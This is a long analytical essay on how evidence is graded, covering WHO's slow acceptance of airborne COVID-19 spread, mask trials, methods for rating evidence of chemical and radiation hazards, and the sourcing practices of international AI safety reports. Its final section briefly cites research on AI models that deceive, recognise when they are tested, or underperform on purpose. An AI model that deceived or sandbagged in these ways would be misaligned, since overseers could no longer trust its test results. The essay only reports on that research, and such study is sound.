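### What the mask studies found

WHO also commissioned the main review behind its June advice on masks. *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission* (Chu, Akl and colleagues, 2020) found 172 observational studies of COVID-19 and the related diseases SARS and MERS, but no randomized trials. Schünemann, who had argued for separating evidence from opinion, led the team. In the studies that adjusted for confounders, wearing a mask or respirator was associated with an odds ratio for infection of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.34), or about 14 fewer infections per 100 people exposed.

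The team rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The effect was large enough to justify a higher rating, but they kept it low because the results were inconsistent and the studies were at risk of bias. Most of the studies were of health workers, many of them treating SARS patients, so they were indirect evidence about shoppers in cloth masks.

The first large mask trial of the pandemic ran in Denmark in April and May 2020. Bundgaard and colleagues randomly assigned about 6,000 adults either to receive 50 surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or to receive neither. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the control group had caught the virus. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23, so masks might have cut infections by nearly half or increased them by about a fifth. Fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing the masks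 exactly as instructed. The trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer, while WHO recommended fabric masks mainly to keep infected wearers from passing the virus on.

To measure both effects, Abaluck and colleagues randomized 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults, between November 2020 and April 2021. Free masks and a promotion campaign raised proper mask use from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test fell by about 9% (interval 0% to 18%). The reduction was 11% in villages given surgical masks, but the result for cloth masks was too imprecise to show whether they helped. Universal mask use could have a larger effect, because most people in the villages given masks still did not wear them.

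Chikina, Pegden and Recht pointed out that the raw case counts were almost equal, at 1,106 in the control villages and 1,086 in the mask villages. The rates differ mainly because staff enrolled about 14,000 more people in the mask villages. Staff knew which villages were receiving masks, so they may have enrolled a different mix of people there.

In January 2023 a Cochrane review by Jefferson and colleagues combined such trials with older ones on influenza. For medical masks compared with no masks, the relative risk of laboratory-confirmed infection was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate certainty and concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. That rating looks too high, because the interval runs from 28% fewer infections to 42% more. This is wide enough to rate the evidence down two levels for imprecision, so "may" would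 have been better than "probably" in the conclusion.

Many commentators went further and said that masks don't work. In a statement that March, Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called this reading inaccurate and misleading. Soares-Weiser explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The statement also included an apology for unclear wording in the plain-language summary.

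Newer trials have not settled the matter. Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024) asked some of 4,647 Norwegian adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks and the rest not to. In the mask group, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others, but knowing they had worn a mask may have led people to report fewer symptoms. Among about 1,000 health workers in four countries, Loeb and colleagues (2022) found COVID-19 in 10.5% of those assigned medical masks and 9.3% of those assigned respirators. The confidence interval ran from 23% less risk with medical masks to 69% more, which is too wide to show that the two protect equally well.

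WHO was therefore right in April 2020 that the evidence on public masking was weak. But a panel can recommend something on weak evidence, and cloth masks were cheap and fairly safe.

### Three explanations for the delay

One explanation is that WHO demanded trials when it should have relied on evidence from outbreaks and physics. In its June guidance, WHO did call for "high quality research including randomized trials" to fill the gaps on airborne transmission. Trials of masks are poorly suited to showing whether a virus is airborne. If respirators do no better than medical masks in a trial, the virus may still be airborne, because staff may have worn the respirators badly or caught the virus at home. British officials reasoned similarly to WHO. Susan Hopkins of the UK Health Security Agency told the country's Covid-19 Inquiry that respirators did better in the laboratory but that clinical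 trial results were "very mixed", according to Pulse Today.

But WHO sometimes gave advice without waiting for trials. In the same June document, it told all clinical staff in affected areas to wear medical masks throughout their shifts, although no study had evaluated the practice for this virus. Most of the panel supported the advice "despite the lack of evidence" because they highly valued preventing infections. WHO could have applied the same reasoning to airborne spread.

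A better explanation is that WHO never held the droplet view to the standard it set for aerosols. It asked for proof that virus in the air was infectious, but made no similar demand about droplets. In its March brief, WHO supported the droplet view mainly with early reports of cases and clusters. It added that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission, but did not say how investigators would have recognised it. Aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so either route could explain infections at close range.

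The physics was also weak. WHO counted particles larger than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets. In still air, a 5-micrometre drop of water takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, and a 10-micrometre drop takes about eight minutes. Fall time shrinks with the square of the diameter, so a drop has to be about 100 micrometres across to land within a few seconds. Much of what WHO called droplets could therefore hang in the air for minutes, contrary to its own fact check.

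The remaining explanation is that shortages, cost and politics shaped the advice without anyone saying so. WHO knew about the shortages. In early March 2020 it estimated that the response would need 89 million medical masks a month and urged manufacturers to raise production. By June it was open about how supply affected its advice, at least on masks. The panel listed supply, cost and equity among its considerations, and WHO warned that public use of medical masks could divert them from health workers. It also allowed respirators for ordinary COVID-19 care where they were widely available and staff preferred them.

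The 29 March brief also called for adequate procurement and rational use of protective equipment, but it did not cite shortages as a reason for its conclusions about how the virus spreads. Worry about respirator supply may have made WHO's advisers reluctant to call the virus airborne, but no published document shows that it did. Deborah Cohen of the BBC reported in July 2020, citing unnamed sources, that political lobbying was behind the June advice on masks. If that is correct, lobbying sped up the change in WHO's advice.

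WHO did not have to settle the scientific question to ration respirators. As it noted in its March brief, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended airborne precautions for all COVID-19 care and accepted medical masks when respirators ran short. Milton told NPR (2020) that the CDC had it "exactly right".

### WHO's defence and the case for grading

WHO's defenders can point out that its March advice matched that of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two international societies of intensive care specialists. The virus seemed to spread less readily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and most people who shared a home with a patient did not catch it. WHO published its reasons, updated them and advised people to avoid crowded places well before it used the word "airborne". Some of the disagreement was about the word itself, since an infection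 control specialist who said "not airborne" might have meant only "not like measles".

These points justify uncertainty, but not a fact check in capital letters. Someone reading it in March 2020 could not have known the specialist meaning of "airborne" and might reasonably have concluded that opening a window was pointless.

Supporters of GRADE can also argue that the method was sound but WHO failed to use it where it mattered most. The March brief has no certainty ratings and no account of how WHO searched for studies. WHO described the July brief as "not a systematic review", though it drew on several rapid ones. A panel that rated the evidence for droplets, surfaces and aerosols would probably have rated it low or very low for all three, and could not then have ruled one of them out. Chu and colleagues did use GRADE, and produced a useful review within a few months.

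This defence is largely right about the March statements, but it relies heavily on a method designed for interventions. Duval and colleagues' rating of "very low" does not distinguish 16 probable cases of long-distance spread from a handful of anecdotes. GRADE would have kept WHO from false certainty, but would have helped less in deciding which route mattered most. To decide that, WHO needed people who understood how particles move through air, and needed to count their reasoning as evidence.

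The documents therefore support the double standard as the main explanation for WHO's delay in acknowledging airborne spread. WHO made the delay worse by demanding trials only for the view it already doubted. Supply and cost clearly influenced its advice on masks and respirators, and WHO mostly said so.

### What the inquiries found

Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, told the journal Science in November 2022 that WHO should have called the virus airborne much earlier, based on the evidence it had. Two months earlier, the Lancet's COVID-19 commission had concluded that WHO was too slow to recognise airborne spread and to endorse masks for the public. WHO replied that the commission's report contained omissions and misinterpretations.

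The most detailed official findings concern British guidance, which was similar to WHO's. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) summarises the conclusion of the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, that the initial guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and did not account for the extent of aerosol transmission. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* describes minutes from December 2020 in which Colin Brown, a public health official, recommended respirators in all healthcare settings as a precaution while waiting for evidence. The committee responsible for the guidance rejected his recommendation.

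Hallett had earlier declined to make an interim recommendation on respirators. In that ruling, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry noted that experts and witnesses disagreed about transmission, and disagreed even more about how widely to recommend respirators. That disagreement is reasonable, because accepting that a virus is airborne doesn't show how much a respirator helps on an ordinary ward.

In its final recommendations, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said that future guidance should allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one out. In March 2020, WHO instead ruled out airborne transmission because the evidence for it was incomplete. A committee of clinicians may not know enough physics to decide which routes are plausible, so the Inquiry also wants experts in viral transmission on the body that writes the guidance.

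## Grading evidence that an exposure is hazardous

Researchers could run trials of masks, but they will not randomly assign pregnant women to swallow a suspected poison or office workers to work 60-hour weeks for 20 years. Evidence of harm comes instead from studies of people exposed in everyday life, experiments on animals and laboratory work on cells. GRADE's developers designed the method for treatments, and reviewers who applied it to exposures had no standard way to combine these kinds of evidence. Several groups have since developed methods for doing so, but they disagree about how much to trust each kind of study.

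A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is under given conditions. Bleach is a hazard, but the risk is small if the bottle stays in a locked cupboard. Researchers can identify a hazard using doses that nobody encounters in daily life, but a government setting a limit needs to know the effects of everyday doses.

Mistakes also have different consequences here. A regulator who distrusts weak evidence against a chemical leaves people exposed to it, whereas a panel that distrusts weak evidence for a new drug leaves patients on their existing treatment. Woodruff and Sutton (2014), in *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology*, therefore argue that waiting for better evidence is not a neutral choice.

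### The PECO question

Reviewers of exposures replace PICO with PECO, which stands for population, exposure, comparator and outcome. Choosing a comparator is difficult because often nobody is unexposed. Most Americans, for example, have traces in their blood of perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), an industrial chemical once commonly used to make non-stick coatings. A review of PFOA and fetal growth by Lam, Koustas and colleagues (2014), in *The Navigation Guide*, compared people with higher and lower exposure. It had a separate PECO question for animals, which researchers can dose and compare with untreated controls.

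In 2018, Rebecca Morgan and colleagues, who led much of the work on adapting GRADE to exposures, set out five ways to choose the comparison. For example, reviewers studying noise and hearing loss could ask about the effect of each extra 10 decibels, or compare the noisiest and quietest groups in the data. They could also use a cut-off from another population, a level already known to be harmful, or a reduction that some measure could achieve. The choice depends on how much the reviewers know and what decision they must inform.

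### The Navigation Guide

A group of 22 clinicians and scientists began work on the Navigation Guide in 2009. Its users specify the question, search for studies, and rate the human and animal evidence separately before combining the two. They can then grade a recommendation, considering how many people are exposed, whether safer alternatives exist and what people value.

Human observational studies start at moderate certainty, one level above GRADE's usual starting point. Woodruff and Sutton argue that experiments on people are nearly always unethical in this field, so observational studies are the best human evidence available. That is a good reason to act on such studies but a weaker reason to trust their results, because confounding is no smaller when a trial is impossible. Woodruff and Sutton also cite a US Institute of Medicine panel that preferred observational studies for finding the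 causes of disease.

Lam and colleagues tested the method on PFOA, with 18 human studies and 21 animal studies. In the nine human studies that could be pooled, babies were on average 18.9 grams lighter for each extra nanogram of PFOA per millilitre of blood serum (interval 7.9 to 29.8 grams). The reviewers found no reason to upgrade or downgrade this evidence, so its rating stayed at moderate.

Animal experiments start at a high rating because researchers control the dose, as in a randomized trial. The studies of mice and rats lost one level because most had probably not concealed which animals would get which dose, or blinded the staff. Studies of chickens, fish and fruit flies lost another level for indirectness, since an embryo in an egg develops differently from one in a womb. The reviewers set these studies aside.

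The reviewers then rated each body of evidence as "sufficient" or "limited" evidence of toxicity, "inadequate" evidence, or evidence of a lack of toxicity. Sufficient human evidence leads to the verdict "known to be toxic", whatever the animal studies show. Limited human evidence leads to "probably toxic" if the animal evidence is sufficient, and otherwise "possibly toxic". Lam and colleagues found sufficient evidence in people and in other mammals, and concluded that PFOA is known to be toxic to human development.

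That verdict now looks a little too strong. A woman carrying a small baby may filter less blood through her kidneys and so retain more PFOA, which would mean that the baby's size explains the PFOA level rather than resulting from it. Lam and colleagues considered this and decided that it did not undermine their findings. In 2018, however, Steenland and colleagues grouped the studies by when blood was drawn. Late-pregnancy samples gave a difference of 17.8 grams, but samples from early pregnancy or before conception gave only 3.3 grams, with an interval that included zero. The animal experiments don't have this problem. If the human evidence had been rated limited, the sufficient animal evidence would have led to a rating of "probably toxic" for PFOA.

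Navigation Guide users also look for bias in the opposite direction from GRADE users, because chemical companies gain from studies that find no effect, whereas drug companies gain from trials that find one. Navigation Guide users treat a literature dominated by small, early, negative studies as a warning sign and count a study's funding as a possible source of bias.

### The OHAT approach

The US National Toxicology Program's Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT) developed its own method at about the same time. *Systematic Review and Evidence Integration for Literature-Based Environmental Health Science Assessments* (Rooney, Boyles and colleagues, 2014) divides the method into seven steps. The first four are the same as in any careful systematic review.

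In the fifth step, reviewers rate their confidence in the evidence, starting from four features of a study's design:

- the researchers controlled the exposure
- the exposure came before the outcome
- the researchers measured the outcome in individuals
- the study had a comparison group

An experiment usually has all four features and starts at high. A study that follows exposed and unexposed people forward in time usually has the last three and starts at moderate, while a case report may have only one and start at very low. Reviewers then apply GRADE's reasons for rating evidence down or up. They can also rate it up for a reason they added, that results agree across species, populations or study designs, which is the change Elder wanted for public health.

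In the sixth step, reviewers translate their confidence into a level of evidence. They may conclude that a substance has no effect only if they have high confidence in the negative result. If their confidence is moderate or low, they must call the evidence inadequate. In the last step, they combine the human and animal levels, treating a missing body of evidence as low, and place the substance in one of five categories: known hazard, presumed hazard, suspected hazard, "not classifiable", or "not identified" as a hazard. Evidence about mechanisms can raise or lower the category and, if strong, might support "suspected" by itself.

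OHAT reviewers don't downgrade evidence for unrealistically high doses. They consider human exposure afterwards, when they decide how much concern a hazard warrants. This separates hazard from risk, but a reader who sees only "high confidence" may miss that the rats in a study received a far higher dose than any person would.

### GRADE for exposures, ROBINS-E and the cancer agency

The GRADE working group set up a project group for environmental and occupational health in 2014, according to *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*. In guidance from 2019, Morgan and colleagues extended the ROBINS-I rule to exposures, so human observational evidence can start at high certainty if reviewers use a tool similar to ROBINS-I. Animal evidence normally loses certainty for indirectness. Lam and colleagues instead assumed that results from mammals apply directly to people unless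 there is a biological reason to doubt it. Morgan and colleagues offered no fixed table for combining human and animal ratings into one verdict.

ROBINS-E is the version of ROBINS-I for exposures. *Long-term physical activity, brain structure, and cognitive function*, a review that used the tool, lists seven domains, five of them much the same as in ROBINS-I. The other two are measurement of the exposure and interventions after the exposure. As in ROBINS-I, the worst domain determines the overall rating. Measuring the exposure matters more here than in drug research, because doctors know who got a drug, but people asked about their phone calls ten years ago can only guess.

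WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has classified causes of cancer since the 1970s and does not use GRADE. Its working groups judge the human, animal and mechanistic evidence and place an agent in Group 1 (carcinogenic), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). The Navigation Guide's rules for combining human and animal evidence come from IARC, but since 2019 IARC has given mechanistic evidence more weight than the Navigation Guide does. In 2023 IARC put PFOA in Group 1 based on animal studies and mechanistic evidence from exposed people, although the evidence of cancer in people was limited. Processed meat and asbestos are both in Group 1 because the groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

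| Method | Starting level, human observational studies | Starting level, animal experiments | How reviewers reach one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation Guide | Moderate | High | Fixed table; sufficient human evidence is enough for "known to be toxic" |
| OHAT | Very low to moderate, depending on design | Usually high | Fixed table, then an adjustment for mechanisms |
| GRADE for exposures | High with a ROBINS-type tool, otherwise low | High, but normally rated down for indirectness | Judgment, with no fixed table |
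| IARC | None | None | Fixed rules for human, animal and mechanistic evidence |

Most reviewers do not use a formal system to grade the evidence. *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews* covers 177 reviews of air pollution and reproductive or children's health. Only 18 formally graded the body of evidence, and they used nine different approaches.

### Air quality and the figure of 5 micrograms

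Governments use WHO's air quality guidelines to set legal limits, so the guidelines needed numbers (WHO, 2021). The panel asked how much the risk of death or illness rises with each extra microgram of a pollutant per cubic metre of air, and what the lowest concentration is at which an increase can be measured. It relied mainly on earlier assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Health Canada and IARC to decide whether pollution causes the harm. It did not use GRADE for this or assess the toxicology separately. It also included some outcomes for which those bodies had found only suggestive evidence, such as deaths from long-term exposure to nitrogen dioxide, because death is so serious.

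*Update of the WHO global air quality guidelines* (Pérez Velasco and Jarosińska, 2022) describes how a working group adapted GRADE to assess evidence that an exposure is hazardous. Evidence from observational studies started at moderate certainty because unmeasured confounding remained possible. The group also added statistical checks, including a calculation of how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result.

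The panel unanimously held that evidence that had lost a level for one weakness could regain it for, say, a dose-response gradient. Its methodologist objected, following GRADE's usual practice, but WHO adopted the panel's view.

The main result concerned PM2.5, fine particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, the risk of death from natural causes was 8% higher for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre (interval 6% to 9%). The reviewers rated the certainty as high. An effect of this size is far too small to justify raising the rating by a level on its own. If the reviewers had begun at GRADE's usual starting point and raised the rating only for the dose-response gradient, they would have rated the same evidence as moderate.

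To turn this result into a guideline level, the panel took from each study the concentration that only 5% of participants fell below. The five lowest figures were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 micrograms, which average 4.2. Two of those five studies had found no effect at such low levels. Replacing those two with the next lowest (7.1 and 7.8) raises the average to 4.9. The panel treated any increase in deaths as important, and recommended an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms, half the 2005 level.

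This is a sensible way to find where the data end, but it does not show that 5 micrograms is safe or that 6 is dangerous. Four of the five studies with the lowest exposures were Canadian, so the number also depends on one country's clean air. The 8% estimate is much firmer, and it did not change when the reviewers added studies published up to mid-2020.

Pérez Velasco and Jarosińska report that only 10% of the towns and cities WHO assessed had particle levels in line with the guidelines. WHO therefore kept a series of interim targets, starting at 35 micrograms. It roughly calculates that a population breathing air at that level would have 124 deaths for every 100 at the recommended level.

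### Counting deaths from long working hours

WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, also estimated how many people die from working long hours. According to *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, 488 million people worked at least 55 hours a week in 2016, and 745,194 people died that year from heart disease or stroke as a result. That was 4.9% of all deaths from the two causes.

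The relative risks came from systematic reviews that followed the Navigation Guide where feasible. *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* reports them as 1.17 for heart disease and 1.35 for stroke, compared with working 35 to 40 hours a week. In *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease*, the reviewers judged the evidence of harm sufficient for 55 hours or more a week, but inadequate for 41 to 54 hours.

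If the exposure causes the harm, a simple formula gives the share of deaths due to it:

share = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. Suppose that 20% of a country's adults work very long hours. For stroke, 0.20 × 0.35 is 0.07, and 0.07 ÷ 1.07 attributes 6.5% of deaths to those hours. For heart disease the share is 3.3%, but the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 1.05 to 1.31, which gives shares of 1.0% to 5.8%. WHO and the ILO used a more detailed calculation that allowed for past exposure, age and sex, but it is sensitive to the relative risk in the same way, so a total stated to the last death suggests more precision than the evidence supports.

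The starting level matters here too. An earlier analysis by a large research consortium found similar relative risks, with a sign that stroke risk rose with hours worked but no such pattern for heart disease. Under GRADE's usual rule, the heart disease evidence would start at low certainty, with no obvious reason to upgrade it. Under the Navigation Guide, it starts at moderate. Readers would probably take the death count less seriously if they were told that the evidence for a 17% increase was of low certainty.

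Any such count also depends on p, and reviewers had no established way to grade evidence about how common an exposure is. *Assessing the quality of evidence in studies estimating prevalence of exposure* explains that WHO and the ILO had to devise one. GRADE's domains fit a survey of working hours poorly because such a survey needs a representative sample much more than a control group.

### Radiofrequency fields in people and rats

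In 2011, IARC classified radiofrequency fields, which mobile phones and their masts emit, as possibly carcinogenic. According to *Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks*, WHO surveyed scientists in 2018 about which health effects mattered most. It then commissioned a series of systematic reviews. The protocol for the review of cancer in people, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, adopted OHAT's approach because GRADE's version for exposures was still under development.

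Karipidis and colleagues published the main human results in 2024, drawing on 63 articles from 22 countries. The relative risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, was 1.01 for mobile phone users (interval 0.89 to 1.13), and it did not rise with years of use or total call time. The researchers reported moderate certainty that phone use likely does not cause brain tumours.

In 2025 Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 animal studies and found little or no evidence of cancer in most organs, but high certainty evidence that male rats developed more gliomas and more malignant schwannomas of the heart, which are tumours of nerve tissue. An important source was the National Toxicology Program's experiment, which exposed rats to phone signals for about nine hours a day over two years. None of the 90 male control rats developed the heart tumour, compared with 5 of 90 males at the highest exposure to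 one kind of signal and 6 of 90 at the highest exposure to another. Those rats absorbed about 75 times as much energy per kilogram as the international whole-body limit for the public allows. The control males also died younger than the exposed males, which gave tumours less time to appear.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Mevissen and colleagues rated evidence of a hazard, and under OHAT's rules the extreme dose did not count against that evidence. Karipidis and colleagues mostly studied risk from ordinary phone use. A field could cause tumours in heavily exposed rats and still have no detectable effect on people who hold a phone to their ear. Dose may not fully explain the difference, since the Ramazzini Institute in Italy also reported heart tumours in male rats at much lower exposures, similar to those near phone masts.

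The human result is less conclusive than "likely does not" suggests, at least under OHAT's rules, because they treat moderate confidence in a negative result as inadequate evidence. Karipidis and colleagues used GRADE's wording, which allows a moderate rating for the absence of an important effect. Neither convention is wrong, but a reader could find the same data reassuring under GRADE and inconclusive under OHAT.

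Lin criticized the reviews on other grounds in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*. Lin wrote that up to half the money raised for WHO's electromagnetic fields project had come from industry, and that people with ties to ICNIRP, the commission behind the international limits, had helped to staff the project. Lin also accused some of the reviewers of being convinced that heat is the only danger. A reply, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure*, said that the reviewers had not dismissed other effects but had found most of the studies too poor to support confident conclusions.

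Money and connections are reasons to check a review closely, but they don't show where it went wrong. A more useful criticism is that comparing users with non-users groups people who made a few calls with people who talked for hours a day. In Interphone, a 13-country study published in 2010, the tenth of users with the most call time had 40% higher odds of glioma. But regular users as a whole had 19% lower odds than other people. Phones are unlikely to prevent brain tumours, so bias probably distorted the study, and the result for heavy users may be unreliable too.

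IARC's advisers asked for a new evaluation of radiofrequency fields as a high priority in 2019 and again in 2024, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*. Under IARC's current rules, the fields would normally move up from "possibly carcinogenic" to "probably carcinogenic" if a working group accepted the animal evidence as sufficient and still considered the human evidence limited. If the group decided that newer human studies had made the human evidence inadequate, the classification could stay at "possibly carcinogenic".

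### Whether an ideal trial is a fair standard

ROBINS-E compares each study with a hypothetical randomized trial, an approach it inherited from ROBINS-I. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* reports that researchers tried an early version on more than 70 studies. They concluded that the comparison misses some of the biases that matter most for exposures, and that the overall rating does not separate studies with one flaw from studies with several. In their example, a review of blood clots in women taking a contraceptive pill, studies that used good medical databases were rated at serious or critical risk of bias because the records lacked details such as family history. A much weaker study, in which women reported their own clots, got a similar rating.

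Occupational health researchers have particular reason to object to GRADE's low starting level for observational studies. Much of what we know about asbestos and benzene comes from following workers for decades, and such studies always provide weaker evidence than a trial. *Occupational Benzene Exposure and Risk of Male Genital Cancers* also criticizes the low starting level, which may not reflect how strong the best of these studies are.

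A departure from the ideal trial can make a finding of harm more convincing if it biases the results towards showing no harm. People with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, which includes those too ill to work. Suppose that national death rates predict 100 deaths in a factory's workforce, but only 80 would occur without the factory's dust because the workers are healthier. If 96 die, the dust has killed 16 people, yet the factory appears slightly safer than the country as a whole. A reviewer who marks the comparison as biased without considering the direction of the bias would discount the study, even though the bias hides harm. OHAT reviewers can rate evidence up when a bias hides harm in this way.

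Defenders of the ideal trial reply that it is an aid to thinking and never has to be run. A reviewer who imagines assigning new workers to the dusty job on their first day will notice that a study of long-serving staff has missed everyone who fell ill and left. Morgan and colleagues also removed the automatic penalty for observational studies by starting them at a higher level. In the finished tool, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2024, reviewers also judge the likely direction of the bias and whether it threatens the conclusion. *Association of road traffic noise exposure with dementia or cognitive impairment*, a 2026 review, repeats some of the criticisms but still uses ROBINS-E, on the grounds that it is more comprehensive than the alternatives.

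The reply is convincing about the imaginary trial, but it doesn't justify letting the worst domain decide a study's overall rating. WHO's air quality group avoided that rule by giving studies no overall rating. Its reviewers took one domain at a time and compared the results of studies at higher and lower risk of that bias, so they could see whether the flaw had made any difference.

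## The evidence behind international AI assessments

WHO's air quality panel had 25 published studies of fine particles and death, and could check whether the weaker studies had changed the result. People who assess advanced AI for governments may have only a company's account of its own test of a model that outsiders cannot use. Two international bodies now summarise such evidence, but neither describes a formal method for grading it.

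### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first edition came out in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

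More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior academics, civil society groups, companies, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, which assesses the kind of product they sell. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

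The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February for three-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not cover military uses of AI. In July 2026, about three months after its first meeting, the panel published a preliminary report on seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A full report is due in 2027, in time for an intergovernmental meeting in New York that May.

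Officially, neither body makes policy recommendations. The UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Yet its members wrote in July that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and named "the most urgent governance shift required". At WHO, a document that implied a recommendation in this way would count as a guideline and go to the Guidelines Review Committee. The UN panel has no equivalent committee. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That protects the members from governments, but also means that no outside committee checks their methods.

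### How the two bodies choose sources and state confidence

A WHO review team has to explain how it searched for studies and why it rejected some. The UN panel's report contains no search strategy or rule for including sources, and its members write that they had "full discretion" over the content. Bengio and colleagues describe their reviewers in detail, but their process has no rating scale. The May 2024 interim edition of their report listed signs of a good source, such as clear methods, frank discussion of limitations and influence among scientists. The 2025 edition also put an asterisk beside references from AI companies. This is an easy way to show readers who had an interest in a result, though it leaves them to decide how much to discount it.

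The UN panel expresses its confidence in everyday language. It says evidence "is growing" on one point and "is accumulating" on another, and readers cannot tell which evidence is stronger. The panel is clearest about uncertainty when it lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity, jobs, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work.

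Elsewhere the panel is more confident about jobs than this list supports. One study found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel calls the contrast evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It may be, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, and a GRADE reviewer would consider that difference before attributing the contrast to institutions.

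The panel's mandate also includes documenting disagreement. The panel presents outside experts' differing economic forecasts side by side, but it doesn't document disagreement among its own members. They state only that the report reflects a broad consensus and that nobody has to endorse every point. Even WHO's old committee rules allowed dissenters to have their opinions and reasons recorded.

The panel had only three months to produce a report with 386 references, and some mistakes got through. A sentence on the benefits of well-designed AI tools in schools cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. The panel also reports a survey whose median forecast for annual US productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2%. It attributes the whole 1.2% to AI in the main text, but a footnote gives the figure as total growth, of which AI's share might be small. These mistakes don't affect the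 panel's main conclusions. Still, under the AMSTAR checklist, two people should extract data independently, because such errors are easy to make and hard for readers to spot.

In the launch announcement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said that the realities it described were now "independently verified". This went further than the panel had. Its summary of other people's research is useful but does not verify their findings.

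### What one section of the UN report cites

The UN panel devotes one section of its report to the claim that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The section cites 17 sources. In the table, each source counts once, under the publication type given in the panel's reference list, so a paper listed there as a preprint counts as a preprint even if a journal or conference later accepted it.

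| Type of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 10 | Studies of leaked test answers and of whether models recognise tests; the International AI Safety Report |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 4 | A survey of deception by AI; a study of models that underperform on purpose |
| Incident databases | 2 | Collections run by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Official documents | 1 | Draft European guidance on reporting serious incidents |
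| System cards | 0 | None |

Preprints are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. At least one of the ten, on whether a model's internal state reveals that it is lying, had appeared in reviewed conference proceedings, so the table somewhat overstates how much of the research was unreviewed. The four papers listed as peer-reviewed date from 2023 to 2025. If the panel had excluded all preprints, its section on how fast the field is moving would have included no research from 2026.

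Peer review is also only a rough guide to quality, because reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. A preprint with public data and code may be easier to check than a journal article about a private model. Two of the ten preprints came from AI developers. In one, OpenAI tested models on paid work, and in the other, Anthropic studied how people use its products. Outsiders cannot fully repeat Anthropic's study, because only Anthropic has the users' conversations.

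This section deals with measuring AI. When the panel discusses AI's effects on people, its mix of evidence is different and sometimes includes randomized trials, which are familiar to WHO reviewers. In one trial, with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice mathematics problems by 48%, but the students who had used it did worse in a later assessment. A version designed to give hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance.

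The International AI Safety Report is the only one of the 17 sources cited for a central claim, that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Readers should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

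### System cards and evidence that companies hold

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release. The UN panel uses several similar company documents. For example, it reports that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws that people had missed for years, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Its sources for this are an Anthropic announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The panel also gives a score of 83.1% on a hacking benchmark without citing a source.

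Mozilla's figures are the more persuasive evidence because its own engineers, rather than Anthropic, counted the repairs to Mozilla's software. They fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Some of the increase may reflect more effort by Mozilla's staff as well as a better model.

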